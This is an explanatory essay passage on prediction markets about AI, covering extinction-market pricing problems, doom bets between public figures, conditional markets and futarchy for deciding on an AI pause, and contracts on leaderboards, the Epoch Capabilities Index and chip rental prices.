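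A long wait has the opposite effect. On 12 June 2026, the question "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" stood at 14% with 814 traders, according to Dillard's *Manifold Creator* listing on Accrue. Someone certain that humanity will survive could buy NO at Ṁ0.86 and receive Ṁ1 in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a Manifold user's notes on such markets, points out that neither side has much reason to bet. So 14% may be too low because worried people can't profit from buying YES, or too high because everyone else has better uses for their mana.

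People do buy YES on extinction, however. Mana is play money, so some users bet it to keep score or to state an opinion. A trader can also sell her YES shares at a profit if other people become more worried before 2100. *Betting on AI risk* suggests staking reputation instead of money, because a person whose warnings start to come true gains standing before the catastrophe itself.

These motives explain why such markets have traders, but they don't make the prices accurate. A reader of Kendiukhov's list of doom markets called them "mana-weighted polls" and advised interpreting them with caution. They may be even less informative than that, because rich users peg some of the prices, according to *Manifold Markets isn't very good*. In an ordinary market, such users would eventually lose their mana to people who knew better. In these markets they lose it slowly, if at all, and anyone who wrongly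 bet on survival would not be alive when the bet was settled.

### Catastrophe prices compared

| Question | Price | Date | Size | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 (Manifold) | 14% | 12 June 2026 | 814 traders | YES can't collect and NO must wait until 2100 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Manifold, Martin Randall's market) | 5% | Apparently early 2025 | — | YES can't collect |
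| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Manifold, Yudkowsky's market) | 13% | Apparently early 2025 | — | All bets are void in 2027 |
| AI kills over 5% of humans within three months, before 2030 (Manifold) | 5% | 16 March 2025 | 7 traders | One bet could move it a long way |
| Human extinction by 2100 from any cause (Metaculus) | 1% | 8 November 2025 | — | Nobody can score a forecaster who is too optimistic |
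| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people before 2100 (Metaculus) | 2% | 29 October 2025 | 76 forecasters | As above, for nearly everyone |

*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, which compares forecasts from Manifold and Metaculus, reports the gap between the two Manifold markets for 2030. Yudkowsky tried to avoid the payoff problem by making his market return all bets in 2027, while letting traders keep any profit from selling earlier. Someone who buys at 13% and sells at 20% after an alarming accident makes a profit whether or not extinction follows. But the trader who buys from her gets her mana back in 2027, so extinction never affects anyone's payout. Traders are therefore betting on one another's future opinions, much like UMA's voters. The essay adds that Yudkowsky's question may attract people who share his fears, which could explain the higher price just as well as the rules do.

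The same essay found prices of 12% or 13% for extinction by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150, and concluded that forecasters see little risk between 2060 and 2150. The prices may reflect that view, but they would be just as flat if nobody had thought about the later dates, and somebody who thought the 2150 price should be 30% could not profit by betting on it.

Forecasting on Metaculus is free, so worried people can enter their true estimates without tying up money. If the payoff problem were the main distortion on Manifold, Metaculus should show the higher risk. Instead, Metaculus showed 1% on a question by jzima (2017) and 2% on *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), far below Manifold's 14%. The long wait NO bettors face for a payout could explain the gap, as could a more worried set of users on Manifold.

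Metaculus has a milder version of the payoff problem. A forecaster who cares only about her score should enter nearly 0% for extinction, because nobody will be left to mark her down if she is wrong. Forecasts may also be careless. In a comment on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, a trader multiplied five Metaculus forecasts and got a 3.6% risk for this decade alone, when the direct forecast was 1.4% for the period up to 2100. More recent figures are more consistent. Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100, a 27% chance that AI would be the cause of such a catastrophe, a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people, and a 22% chance that extinction would follow a collapse of that size. The product of these forecasts is about 1%.

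Some markets have too few traders for any of this to matter. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* closes in 2100. On 19 April 2026 it had eight traders, and OpenAI was at 24%. By 9 May, after one more trader and another Ṁ50 in trades, OpenAI was at 48%, behind Anthropic at 55%. The thirteen options added up to 365%, which is possible because several can resolve YES. Taken literally, the prices imply that traders expect between three and four responsible organizations on average. The prices mostly reflect the casual bets of nine people, and they don't measure how likely extinction is, because the question assumes it happens.

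### If AI makes everyone rich

The future accelerationists hope for creates a similar difficulty, because money won in a world of plenty may matter less to the winner. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 30% chance and thinks that, if it comes, a dollar will be worth a fifth as much to her as it would be otherwise. A dollar she simply keeps is worth 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7, or 0.76, on average. A YES share is worth 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. She should therefore pay at most 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8 cents, for YES, and the price understates her belief by 22 percentage points. If w is the worth of a dollar when the event happens, compared with its worth when it doesn't, the price she should accept is

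P = (p × w) / (p × w + 1 − p)

With w at zero, the formula gives the extinction problem.

| A possible reason | w | Price if she believes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives the event | 0 | 0% |
| AGI makes most goods very cheap | 0.2 | 8% |
| AGI kills everyone before the payout in half the cases | 0.5 | 18% |
| A dollar is worth the same either way | 1 | 30% |
| AGI takes her job, so she needs money more | 2 | 46% |

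AI Impacts raised the case in the third row in its survey of markets on AI's arrival. Because many people think human-level AI might lead to extinction, the payoff problem can also distort prices on when it will arrive. The last row shows that automation could raise the price instead of lowering it. Which effect is larger depends on whether a trader expects to own a share of the new wealth or to lose her wages to automation.

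These effects should be small for the contracts on an AGI announcement, which pay soon after the announcement, probably long before the economy has changed. They should also be smaller in mana, which can't buy goods. A bet on the economy itself is more exposed to them. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's wager with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on whether AI will transform the world economy by the end of 2044. One way for Karnofsky to win $5,000 is for world output to rise fourfold after inflation. If his own income also rose fourfold, and he valued each doubling of wealth equally, each dollar he won would be worth a quarter as much to him as it is now. But Karnofsky suspects that the change could also be dramatically bad, in which case he might urgently need the money.

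The best-known market on a good future is Yudkowsky's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* on Manifold. It closes in 2200 and had 559 traders and Ṁ360,000 of trading as of 25 March 2026. "Okay" means that the future achieves at least 20% of the best attainable value and that nobody now living dies or suffers another awful fate. A reader of *Manifold*, the post announcing the market, asked why 20% should count as okay and 0.00002% should not. If an AI gave humanity a single galaxy and kept the rest, people might be delighted, but the outcome would not meet Yudkowsky's definition.

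Traders are betting on the reason for the good outcome. The three leading options stood at 17%, 15% and 13%:

- A method like today's "just works", for example training an AI on human writing and rewarding it for being kind.
- Alignment turns out to be easier than Yudkowsky predicts.
- AI systems do the alignment research successfully.

The two options that depend on delaying AGI totaled 12%. That figure may be low only because traders think delay is unlikely to be tried, so it doesn't show that they think delay would fail.

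All these prices assume an okay outcome, so they would be the same whether traders gave it a 90% chance or a 1% chance. Yudkowsky warns on the page that a long list of happy endings can make them seem more probable than they are. Nearly all the options pay out in a similarly rich world, so the lower value of winnings there affects them about equally and does little to distort the comparison between them. But an option that only mocks long lists of happy endings stood at 3%, above four serious ones, and a trader who sold it would have to wait until 2200 to be proved right. On Manifold in August 2025, one trader urged another to leave the market and bet on "things that resolve sooner". The other refused, saying they cared more about the survival of family and friends than about winning a bet.

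### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can bet on human extinction if the optimist pays at the start. Caplan (2017), an economist, sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The terms favour Caplan, who wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface.

Caplan saw the deal as mostly a bet on interest rates, because doubling $100 in thirteen years requires a return of 5.5% a year above inflation. Scott Sumner, another economist, commented that apart from the publicity it was just a loan. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing in practice if the world had ended. The bank loan would be better for him however certain he was of doom, so we can't infer the probability he gave it from the terms of the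 bet. Yudkowsky said the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 and was joking about using Caplan's winning streak to save the world.

A commenter there described an older bet on a different belief. He paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned and the world survives it. Yudkowsky owes nothing while no such AI exists, so this bet depends much less on when one arrives.

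A larger bet followed in 2024. Greg Colbourn, who thought there was about an even chance of human extinction by the end of 2027, agreed to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs were alive then. In return, his opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. The opponent put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million and explained his reasoning in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. His main risk was that Colbourn wouldn't pay, but he expected to receive 90% of the promised sum and needed only 60% to do better than by holding shares.

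Doubling money in under four years requires a return of about 21% a year, and critics told Colbourn to borrow elsewhere. He replied that without a steady income he could only get loans against cryptocurrency, at around 10%. His main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger. He most wanted to "bet against an e/acc", because a bet with someone who already worries about AI proves less. One commenter objected that people who accept bad odds for publicity make bets less useful as evidence of belief.

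Guaranteeing repayment is even harder. Colbourn had heard that a contract secured on his house might not be enforceable. Locking up enough money to cover the debt would make the advance payment pointless, because he would lose the use of more money than he had received.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), Colbourn accepts $250 against $500, adjusted for inflation, on the 2017 terms. Caplan adds that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that enough such borrowing would affect interest rates. Scrooge McDuck answers that taking on massive debt is unwise even for someone who expects AI to come soon, because it ruins the borrower if the world survives.

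### Smaller disasters

Another workaround is to bet on disasters that would leave most people alive to collect their winnings. Scrooge McDuck opened markets on whether AI would kill at least a given number of people before 2029. Wars, plagues and financial crises tend to become rarer in a fairly regular way as their size increases, so prices for several sizes of AI disaster might suggest how likely the largest is. When *Probability of AI-caused disaster* checked these markets, traders gave 55% to at least 1,000 deaths and 56% to at least 10,000. These can't both be right, since any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Each market had fewer than fifteen traders.

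Scored forecasts also work better on smaller disasters, because forecasters will probably survive to receive their scores. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters apparently gave an 80% chance that a malfunctioning AI would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 25% chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. If every further tenfold increase in deaths cut the chance by the same proportion, the risk of all eight billion people dying before 2032 would be about 1 in 12,000.

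People disagree about whether the pattern holds at that scale. Many of those who most fear AI expect a capable system to do little visible harm until it could kill everyone at once, rather than progress gradually. Yudkowsky made this point under Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. He thought that in most cases where AI killed that many people, it would kill everybody, and that a disaster which killed half a billion but left Manifold able to settle its bets was not very likely. A trader who agreed with him could think extinction probable and still sell YES at 5%.

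## Can a market tell whether acceleration or a pause would turn out better?

Accelerationists and their opponents disagree most about what a pause in AI development would lead to. The price of an ordinary contract on extinction or AGI can't settle that, because it averages over all the policies governments might adopt. In a conditional market, traders bet on whether one event will happen if another does, and the market refunds their bets if the condition isn't met. Two such markets could address the dispute directly, one on whether AI turns out well if governments pause it, and the other on whether it turns out well if they don't.

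Suppose a trader buys YES in the first market at 60 cents. If governments never pause AI, she gets her 60 cents back. If they do pause it, she receives $1 after a good outcome and nothing after a bad one. She doesn't need to estimate how likely a pause is, so the price should reflect only the chance of a good outcome given a pause.

### Hanson's proposal

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1999 that such markets should guide decisions. He calls the version for governments futarchy. *Futarchy* describes a system in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and traders bet on what it will be with and without each proposed policy. A policy becomes law if market prices clearly imply that it would raise the measure. The measure could start as GDP, and representatives could add health, leisure, inequality and the environment.

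He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines both people's values and their information, but combines the information badly, so he wants to replace only that part. In his view, governments often adopt harmful policies that informed people opposed beforehand, but putting those people in charge would let them serve their own interests. In a market, people who bet on things they don't understand lose money and eventually stop. As evidence, he points to racetrack odds, which predict better than racing experts, and to markets on Hewlett-Packard's printer sales, which beat the company's own forecasts.

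Futarchy is neutral between accelerating AI and pausing it, but voters would still have to decide how much risk to accept for more growth, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. GDP alone would be a dangerous measure because it could soar in an economy that machines had taken over. Nobody would calculate GDP after human extinction, so a market on whether a pause saves humanity has the same payoff problem as any other market on extinction.

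### How a helpful pause can look harmful

Traders can sometimes work out a conditional estimate from ordinary prices. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) uses the Senate candidate Graham Platner as an example. After a scandal, the chance that he would leave the Democratic primary in Maine rose from 9% to 96%, and the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point rise by the 87-point rise (9 / 0.87) gives an estimate that his withdrawal would improve the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. This assumes that the scandal affected the party's chances only by making Platner more likely to withdraw.

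That assumption would often fail for AI. A frightening accident would make a pause more likely and a good outcome less likely, so anyone comparing the two prices would wrongly blame the pause. Conditional markets can mislead in the same way. Suppose that AI is either dangerous or fairly safe, and that officials know better than traders which it is.

| World | Chance | Chance of a pause | Good outcome with a pause | Good outcome without |
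|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Safe | 70% | 10% | 95% | 90% |

A pause happens in the dangerous world with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and in the safe world with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The conditional prices should therefore be

P(good, given a pause) = (0.18 × 0.50 + 0.07 × 0.95) / 0.25 = 63%

P(good, given no pause) = (0.12 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.90) / 0.75 = 82%

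Judging by the market price, a pause looks 19 points worse, although it helps in both worlds. If governments paused AI regardless of the danger, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 95, or 81.5%. If they never paused it, the chance would be 75%. The market price is misleading because most pauses happen in the dangerous world.

With other numbers, the market would make a pause look better than it is. Suppose governments are equally likely to be cooperative or to be racing one another. Cooperative governments pause half the time, and the chance of a good outcome is 80% with a pause and 85% without. Racing governments pause 10% of the time, and the chance is 40% with a pause and 45% without. The market would then show a 73% chance of a good outcome given a pause and 59% given none, even though a pause lowers the chance by five percentage points in both cases.

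*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made it in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, and more forcefully later in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. A decision can also reveal something about the person who makes it. If President Trump sent the military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would raise the odds of nuclear war partly because he might be inclined to take other risks.

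Hanson (2013) argues in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* that anyone who recommends policies because regressions link them to higher GDP should be willing to take similar advice from markets. Dynomight would agree up to a point, and wants more conditional markets, but would treat them as sceptically as any other observational statistics.

### What if the market makes the decision?

In the comments under Dynomight's essay, Hanson argued that traders will settle on whichever conditional probability wins bets, and that decision-makers should use it too. In the example, traders win bets by using 63% and 82% as long as officials act on information that traders lack. If officials committed to following the market, a pause would no longer be a sign of danger, and the prices might reflect how each choice would turn out.

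Dynomight replies that traders may still learn something before the market closes. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, somebody flips the coin with the higher final price, and traders get back their bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders who expect to learn the truth about B before the market closes should pay more for B. Someone who pays 90 cents for B gains 10 cents if it always lands heads. If it always lands tails, its price collapses and she gets her 90 cents back.

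Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market in which traders learned B's nature a day before the close, and they bid B far above A. Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson's response on his blog, accepts that result. It also accepts a harder case in which the bias can last until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that traders learn which kind of coin B is. Either event is equally likely to come first, so B is worth

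0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 74 cents

The top of the fraction is the chance that a bet on B pays out, and the bottom is the chance that it isn't refunded. If the market closes before anyone learns about B, the organiser flips the worse coin.

Dynomight also offers a proof that new payout rules can't fix this while a low final price still cancels the bets. Two traders may agree about everything that will happen if their market goes ahead, but disagree about what the policy would have done in the cases where the bets are cancelled. They expect the same payouts, so they bet the same amount. One commenter thought the problem was limited, because overpaying is safe only while an option is unlikely to be chosen. A trader might buy shares in a drastic cancer treatment that would be right in 1% of cases, expecting a refund in the rest, but would sell if doctors were about to use it on everyone. On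 that view, the price of an unlikely option may be inflated while the top-ranked option is still the right one, but the coin market that closes early is a counterexample.

### Four repairs

Hanson replies that the bias arises only when traders set a price, somebody then learns something new, and somebody decides after that. He advises officials to announce the moment of decision shortly beforehand, and either to reveal what they know or to let people who know it trade. When nobody can say in advance when a decision will be needed, he suggests opening a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option. For example, a government could open a market each month on whether to pause AI now, rule out a pause, or decide later.

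This works if traders know everything relevant that the officials know. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which traders know less, and a company that followed the prices would keep a chief executive it should dismiss. Hanson designed the example as a worst case and considers such reversals rare. But AI policy seems unusually prone to them, because companies and intelligence agencies keep their most alarming findings secret, and an official who traded on secrets might be breaking the law.

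Randomising the decision removes the need for shared information. In one of Hanson's versions, the decision-maker rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to choose the policy. Traders bet on what happens in those cases, where the choice gives them no information about the world. But the government must obey the coin, and a bet on what follows a pause chosen by the coin would be void 71 times out of 72.

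Overcoming Bias also suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that a government would otherwise have made, which does less harm than making changes it doesn't want. A reader asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. In the pause example it would, because random rejections would be so rare among all the cases without a pause that the price conditional on no pause would stay at about 82%. In a separate market on those rejections alone, the price would be 54%, against 63% for the pauses that went ahead, so traders could see that pausing helps. But a government that believed AI was about to escape control probably wouldn't let a random draw stop it from pausing.

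Scott Alexander proposed another fix on Astral Codex Ten in January 2026. In his example, Democrats would add three points more to GDP than Republicans whether or not there is a lucky oil discovery. But a discovery would help both the economy and the Republicans' election chances, so ordinary conditional markets show a gap of only 1.4 points. Alexander would add a second pair of markets on what those conditional prices will be the day before the election. By then everybody will know whether there is oil, and averaging the later prices over both possibilities gives the full three points.

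The same method gives the right answer for the pause if the public learns which world it is in before governments decide. If only officials know, the later prices will still be 63% and 82%, and traders in the second pair of markets will predict those prices. Alexander concedes that his method might not remove hidden influences like this. Unlike an election, a pause also has no fixed date, and governments might decide on one within days of an accident. His second markets have one advantage for distant questions, since they pay out just before the decision, but their traders would be predicting other traders' opinions, including any errors caused by the long wait between the decision and the outcome.

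| Method | Price with a pause | Price without | Needed for a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional markets | 63% | 82% | Officials know nothing that traders don't |
| Known moment, danger public | 50% or 95% | 40% or 90% | Traders know what officials know |
| Coin flip | 81.5% | 75% | The government obeys the coin |
| Random rejection, priced separately | 63% | 54% | The government gives up some pauses it wants |
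| Markets on the later price | 81.5% | 75% | The danger becomes public before the decision |

### The conditional markets people have made

Real markets differ greatly from the ones this theory describes. Several concerned SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models liable for certain catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* resolved NO on 29 September 2024 with 103 traders. The conditional questions drew far fewer traders.

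| Question on Manifold | Price | Traders | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| If SB 1047 passes, will it cover models from more than 10 organisations in 2029? | — | 13 | Cancelled 22 October 2024 |
| If it passes, will it cover an open-source model from outside the leading companies before 2029? | 45% | 6 | January 2025, still open |
| Will Meta make Llama 4 or its equivalent open source? | 50% if SB 1047 becomes law, 77% if not | 16 | July 2025, still open |
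| Will AI leave fewer than 5,000 people alive before 2100? | 45% if an AI is shut down for seeking power before 2050, 13% if none is | 2 | May 2026, open |
| The same | 13% if deep-learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030, 5% if not | 2 | May 2026, open |
| If humanity is alive in 2035, will a moratorium be the main reason? | 17% | 28 | September 2025, open |

The following four Manifold markets were conditional on SB 1047 becoming law, but none was about whether the bill would do any good. In *If passed, will SB 1047 "cover" models/fine-tuned models from more than 10*, one trader thought the price was far too low, put the chance at about 80% and bet Ṁ200. The veto cancelled the market, so the trader got the stake back but made no profit. *If passed, will SB 1047 cover any Open Source model before 2029* should also have been cancelled, but more than three months after the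 veto it was still showing 45%. *Assuming SB 1047 is passed, will the "compute threshold" of 10^26 flop* was about whether California would later relax the law, and *If CA 1047 passes, will we see a cluster of open-source models* was about whether developers would build models just small enough to escape it.

Astral Codex Ten reported that Manifold had already announced in 2024 that creators would usually lose the power to cancel a market, because traders were cashing out profits that a cancellation later took back. Manifold told creators to list every combination of condition and outcome instead. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, had shown the same method. Dividing the price of "war, and the troops move" by the price of "the troops move" gives the chance of war if the troops move.

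Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?* follows this format. In July 2025 its prices were 4% for the law and an open Llama 4, 4% for the law and a closed one, 71% for no law and an open one, and 21% for no law and a closed one. These prices imply a 50% chance of an open model with the law (4 / 8) and 77% without it (71 / 92). The difference is not reliable evidence that regulation discourages openness, because the 50% comes from two prices that should have been close to zero, as the bill had been dead for nine months. Manifold's *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) argues that combined markets are probably a strict improvement on bets that get called off. They would not remove the confounding, though. In the pause example, the four combinations would produce 63% and 82% again.

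The near-extinction market in the table, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, seems to show this problem. Its prices imply that near-extinction is more than three times as likely if a power-seeking AI is shut down. That is more plausibly because a shutdown would be a sign that such systems exist than because it would raise the risk. But with only two traders and Ṁ230 of bets, the prices may not reflect even that. The revenue prices are the closest thing here to a market on acceleration, and they have the same two weaknesses.

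The price of a moratorium in Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* reflects the chance that a moratorium will be the reason if humanity survives, not the chance that humanity will survive if there is a moratorium. A low price may therefore only mean that traders don't expect a moratorium, as with delay in Yudkowsky's market on an okay outcome. An AI winter, a long slump in the field, led at 33%, ahead of benign superintelligence at 27%. On a separate Manifold market, nine traders gave an enforced international moratorium before 2034 a 23% chance in March 2026. Even together, these prices don't show how likely humanity would be to survive with a moratorium or without one.

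### Asking machines instead

AI forecasters can make conditional forecasts without refunds or a crowd of traders, and FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all sell them. Nobody has yet shown that these forecasts are good. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, as if they did not entirely understand the idea of a conditional. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters, but would not guess whether they were better or worse than an average smart person. The institute expected to have a better measure within months.

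A forecaster can try to turn conditional forecasts into a causal one by holding other circumstances fixed. In the pause example, an AI would estimate outcomes separately for the dangerous and safe worlds, then weight those worlds 30% and 70% for both policies, which gives the correct 81.5% and 75%. Ten yes/no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knew of no studies of how well it works. The method also depends on including the circumstances that matter, and an AI that left out how dangerous the technology was would make the same mistake as the market.

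Checking the answers is even harder. If a pause has a 25% chance, any forecast about what follows one has a 75% chance of never being scored, and no real event can show what would have happened under the other policy. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can replay a saved game many times, change a single decision and compare the full range of results with an AI's predictions. Because the game is easier to forecast than the real world, the useful measure is how much accuracy an AI loses between ordinary questions and conditional ones, and then between conditional and causal ones. Researchers can apply that result to AI policy only if the loss is similar outside the game.

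## Do contracts on benchmarks, chips and company values track AI progress better?

Nobody can score the arrival of AGI exactly, so some exchanges have moved from asking when it will arrive to offering contracts on published numbers, such as a model's place on a leaderboard, the rental price of a chip or the value of a company. These contracts usually settle within months, and the judge mostly just has to read a table. But they track AI progress only as well as the numbers they are based on, and each of those numbers can move for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do.

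### Leaderboards

Polymarket's monthly contract on which company has the best AI model has usually relied on Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. Visitors to the site ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the contract pays out on the company whose model has the highest rating at a set hour on the last day of the month. Under the 2025 rules, a tie went to the company whose name came first alphabetically.

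If one model is rated d points above another, visitors should prefer it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 10-point lead means that voters prefer the leading model to the runner-up 51.4% of the time. A YES contract on a company can therefore trade near $1 even when most people could hardly tell its model from the runner-up. The price also doesn't measure how fast AI is improving, because some company leads the table however much or little the models have improved.

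Companies can also raise a model's rating without improving the model. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public later ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before that release. Testing many variants and publishing only the highest-rated one raises a company's rating even if all the variants are equally good. If each rating has a random error of about 5 points, the highest of 27 will be about 10 points too high, which may be enough to decide that month's contract.

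A contract on a test score, such as the best result on a set of hard mathematics problems, measures how well a model does and not just who is ahead. But developers can raise the score by training models on similar problems, and the contract can't track further progress once the best models reach 100%.

### MNX and the Epoch Capabilities Index

MNX, the exchange that Stephen Grugett started with Ian Philips, also of Manifold, has a contract meant to avoid that ceiling. It is called ECI26, and traders bet on the highest score any AI will reach on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates the index from dozens of benchmarks. It assumes that each model m has a single ability C and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a steepness a, so that the model's expected score is

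1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch estimates all these quantities together from the results it has, so a model doesn't need to have taken every test. When an old benchmark becomes too easy to separate the best models, harder ones still can. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

New test results can change the scores of old models. One edition of Epoch's tables gave OpenAI's o1 142.3 and a later one gave it 142.7. The top score is exposed to this because it lies outside the two fixed points:

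score = 150 + 20 × (C − C of GPT-5) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Suppose new results widen the estimated gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5%, and nothing else changes. A model that was 17 points above GPT-5 is now 16.2 points above it, so its score falls from 167 to 166.2 even though the model is the same. A trader whose contract pays by the point loses a little, while one who bought YES on "at least 167" loses the whole stake. The rules therefore have to specify which edition of the table counts, and on what date. The highest of many uncertain estimates is also more likely to be too high than too low, so later results will tend to lower a record score.

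Astral Codex Ten asked Grugett why he wanted a new exchange when he already had Manifold. He answered that he wanted people to use it for hedging, which means betting as insurance against a loss elsewhere. The blog explains the reasoning by quoting Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Well-informed traders profit only if somebody else loses. The losers can be people with foolish opinions, people who pay for information by subsidising a market, or people who accept a small expected loss to make their income safer. Buterin thinks that relying on the foolish corrupts an exchange, and that few people will pay for information that everyone else gets free.

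In his example, an investor's biotech shares will be worth between $80 and $120 if one party wins an election and between $60 and $100 if the other does. A $10 bet on the second party leaves her with between $70 and $110 whichever party wins. He calculates that the lower risk is worth 58 cents to her, so she would take the bet at slightly unfair odds. MNX's founders also expect AI systems to make hedging much cheaper by identifying a business's many small risks and buying a little insurance against each.

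Hedging would bring in money, but it can move a price away from what people believe. As with bets on AGI, a programmer who could lose her job to a new model may pay more for a contract on its success than her own estimate of its chances, because she would need the money more if she lost her job. Speculators would have to sell her the contract until the price came back down, and a thin market may not have enough of them.

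Grugett began with his own money and a team of one or two. MNX later raised $6.4 million in a round led by the investment firm Village Global, according to DigitalToday. The outlet also described a private trial with institutions on a test network and a full launch planned for summer 2026. BigGo Finance's *Crypto Exchange MNX Debuts 2027-Expiry Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic Valuations* (2026) reports that on 13 October MNX launched contracts on the value of private AI companies, though not for US customers. It is unclear whether anyone has yet traded ECI26 for real money.

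MNX runs on MegaETH, a network built on top of Ethereum, and little money is deposited there. The Block's *MEGA commits $30 million to new products, starting with AI inference* (2026) put total deposits on the network at about $12 million in November, down from a peak of more than $245 million.

### The price of computing

Training and running AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which many companies rent by the hour. Kalshi lists yes/no contracts on the rent of five kinds of chip. *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market* (Roberts, 2026) reports that on 6 August, a YES contract on Nvidia's H200 chip renting for an average of more than $5 an hour that month cost 30 cents. The bet is settled using figures from Ornn, a company that tracks chip rents.

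The research firm Allium, which Roberts cites, counted $4.4 million of trading in these contracts up to 27 July, and $285,000 in Polymarket's. The $4.4 million is hundreds of times what Kalshi's contract on AI law had attracted, but less than half of what people bet on one OpenAI release in a single week. By comparison, more than $70 billion of oil futures trade each day.

Allium also found that two days before closing, contract prices typically missed the final value by about 10%. That is a large error if Allium was comparing rents and the contracts covered monthly averages, like the one on the H200, because 28 days of a 30-day average are already known by then. If the rent has been $4 so far, it would have to average $10 on the last two days for the month to finish 10% higher, at $4.40. It is much more likely that nobody had corrected the prices than that rents suddenly jumped that much.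 Allium concluded that the contracts weren't ready for serious hedging.

A yes/no contract is a poor hedge because YES on "above $5" pays the same $1 whether the rent is $5.01 or $8. A futures contract pays in proportion to the change. CME Group, the largest American derivatives exchange, designed two futures contracts, on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. According to CME Group's *Compute Futures*, each covers 730 chip-hours, or one month's use of one chip, with monthly contracts reaching three years ahead. A company that rents 100 H100s could buy 100 contracts for a given month. If the rent rose by $1 an hour, it would receive $73,000 (100 × 730 × $1), which would cover the increase in its bill.

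CME Group (2026) announced in August that trading in its AI compute futures would start on 5 October, subject to review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC extended its review in September and again in November, so trading has not started and there is no volume to report. The second delay rules out trading before early 2027, according to *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that relays reporting by the Financial Times and The Information. CME accepted another 60 days on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime.

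Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reported that Terry Duffy, CME's chief executive, had complained in August about the long review when Kalshi already offered something similar. The regulator has reason for caution. Companies mostly negotiate rental prices privately, a few suppliers dominate, and CME's index covers only on-demand rentals from smaller cloud companies, leaving out larger providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, warned the regulator that somebody could move such an index cheaply. A trader with a large futures position could overpay for a few rentals and earn the money back many times over.

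Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", supports the new market. The firm told the CFTC that trading could move offshore without American futures.

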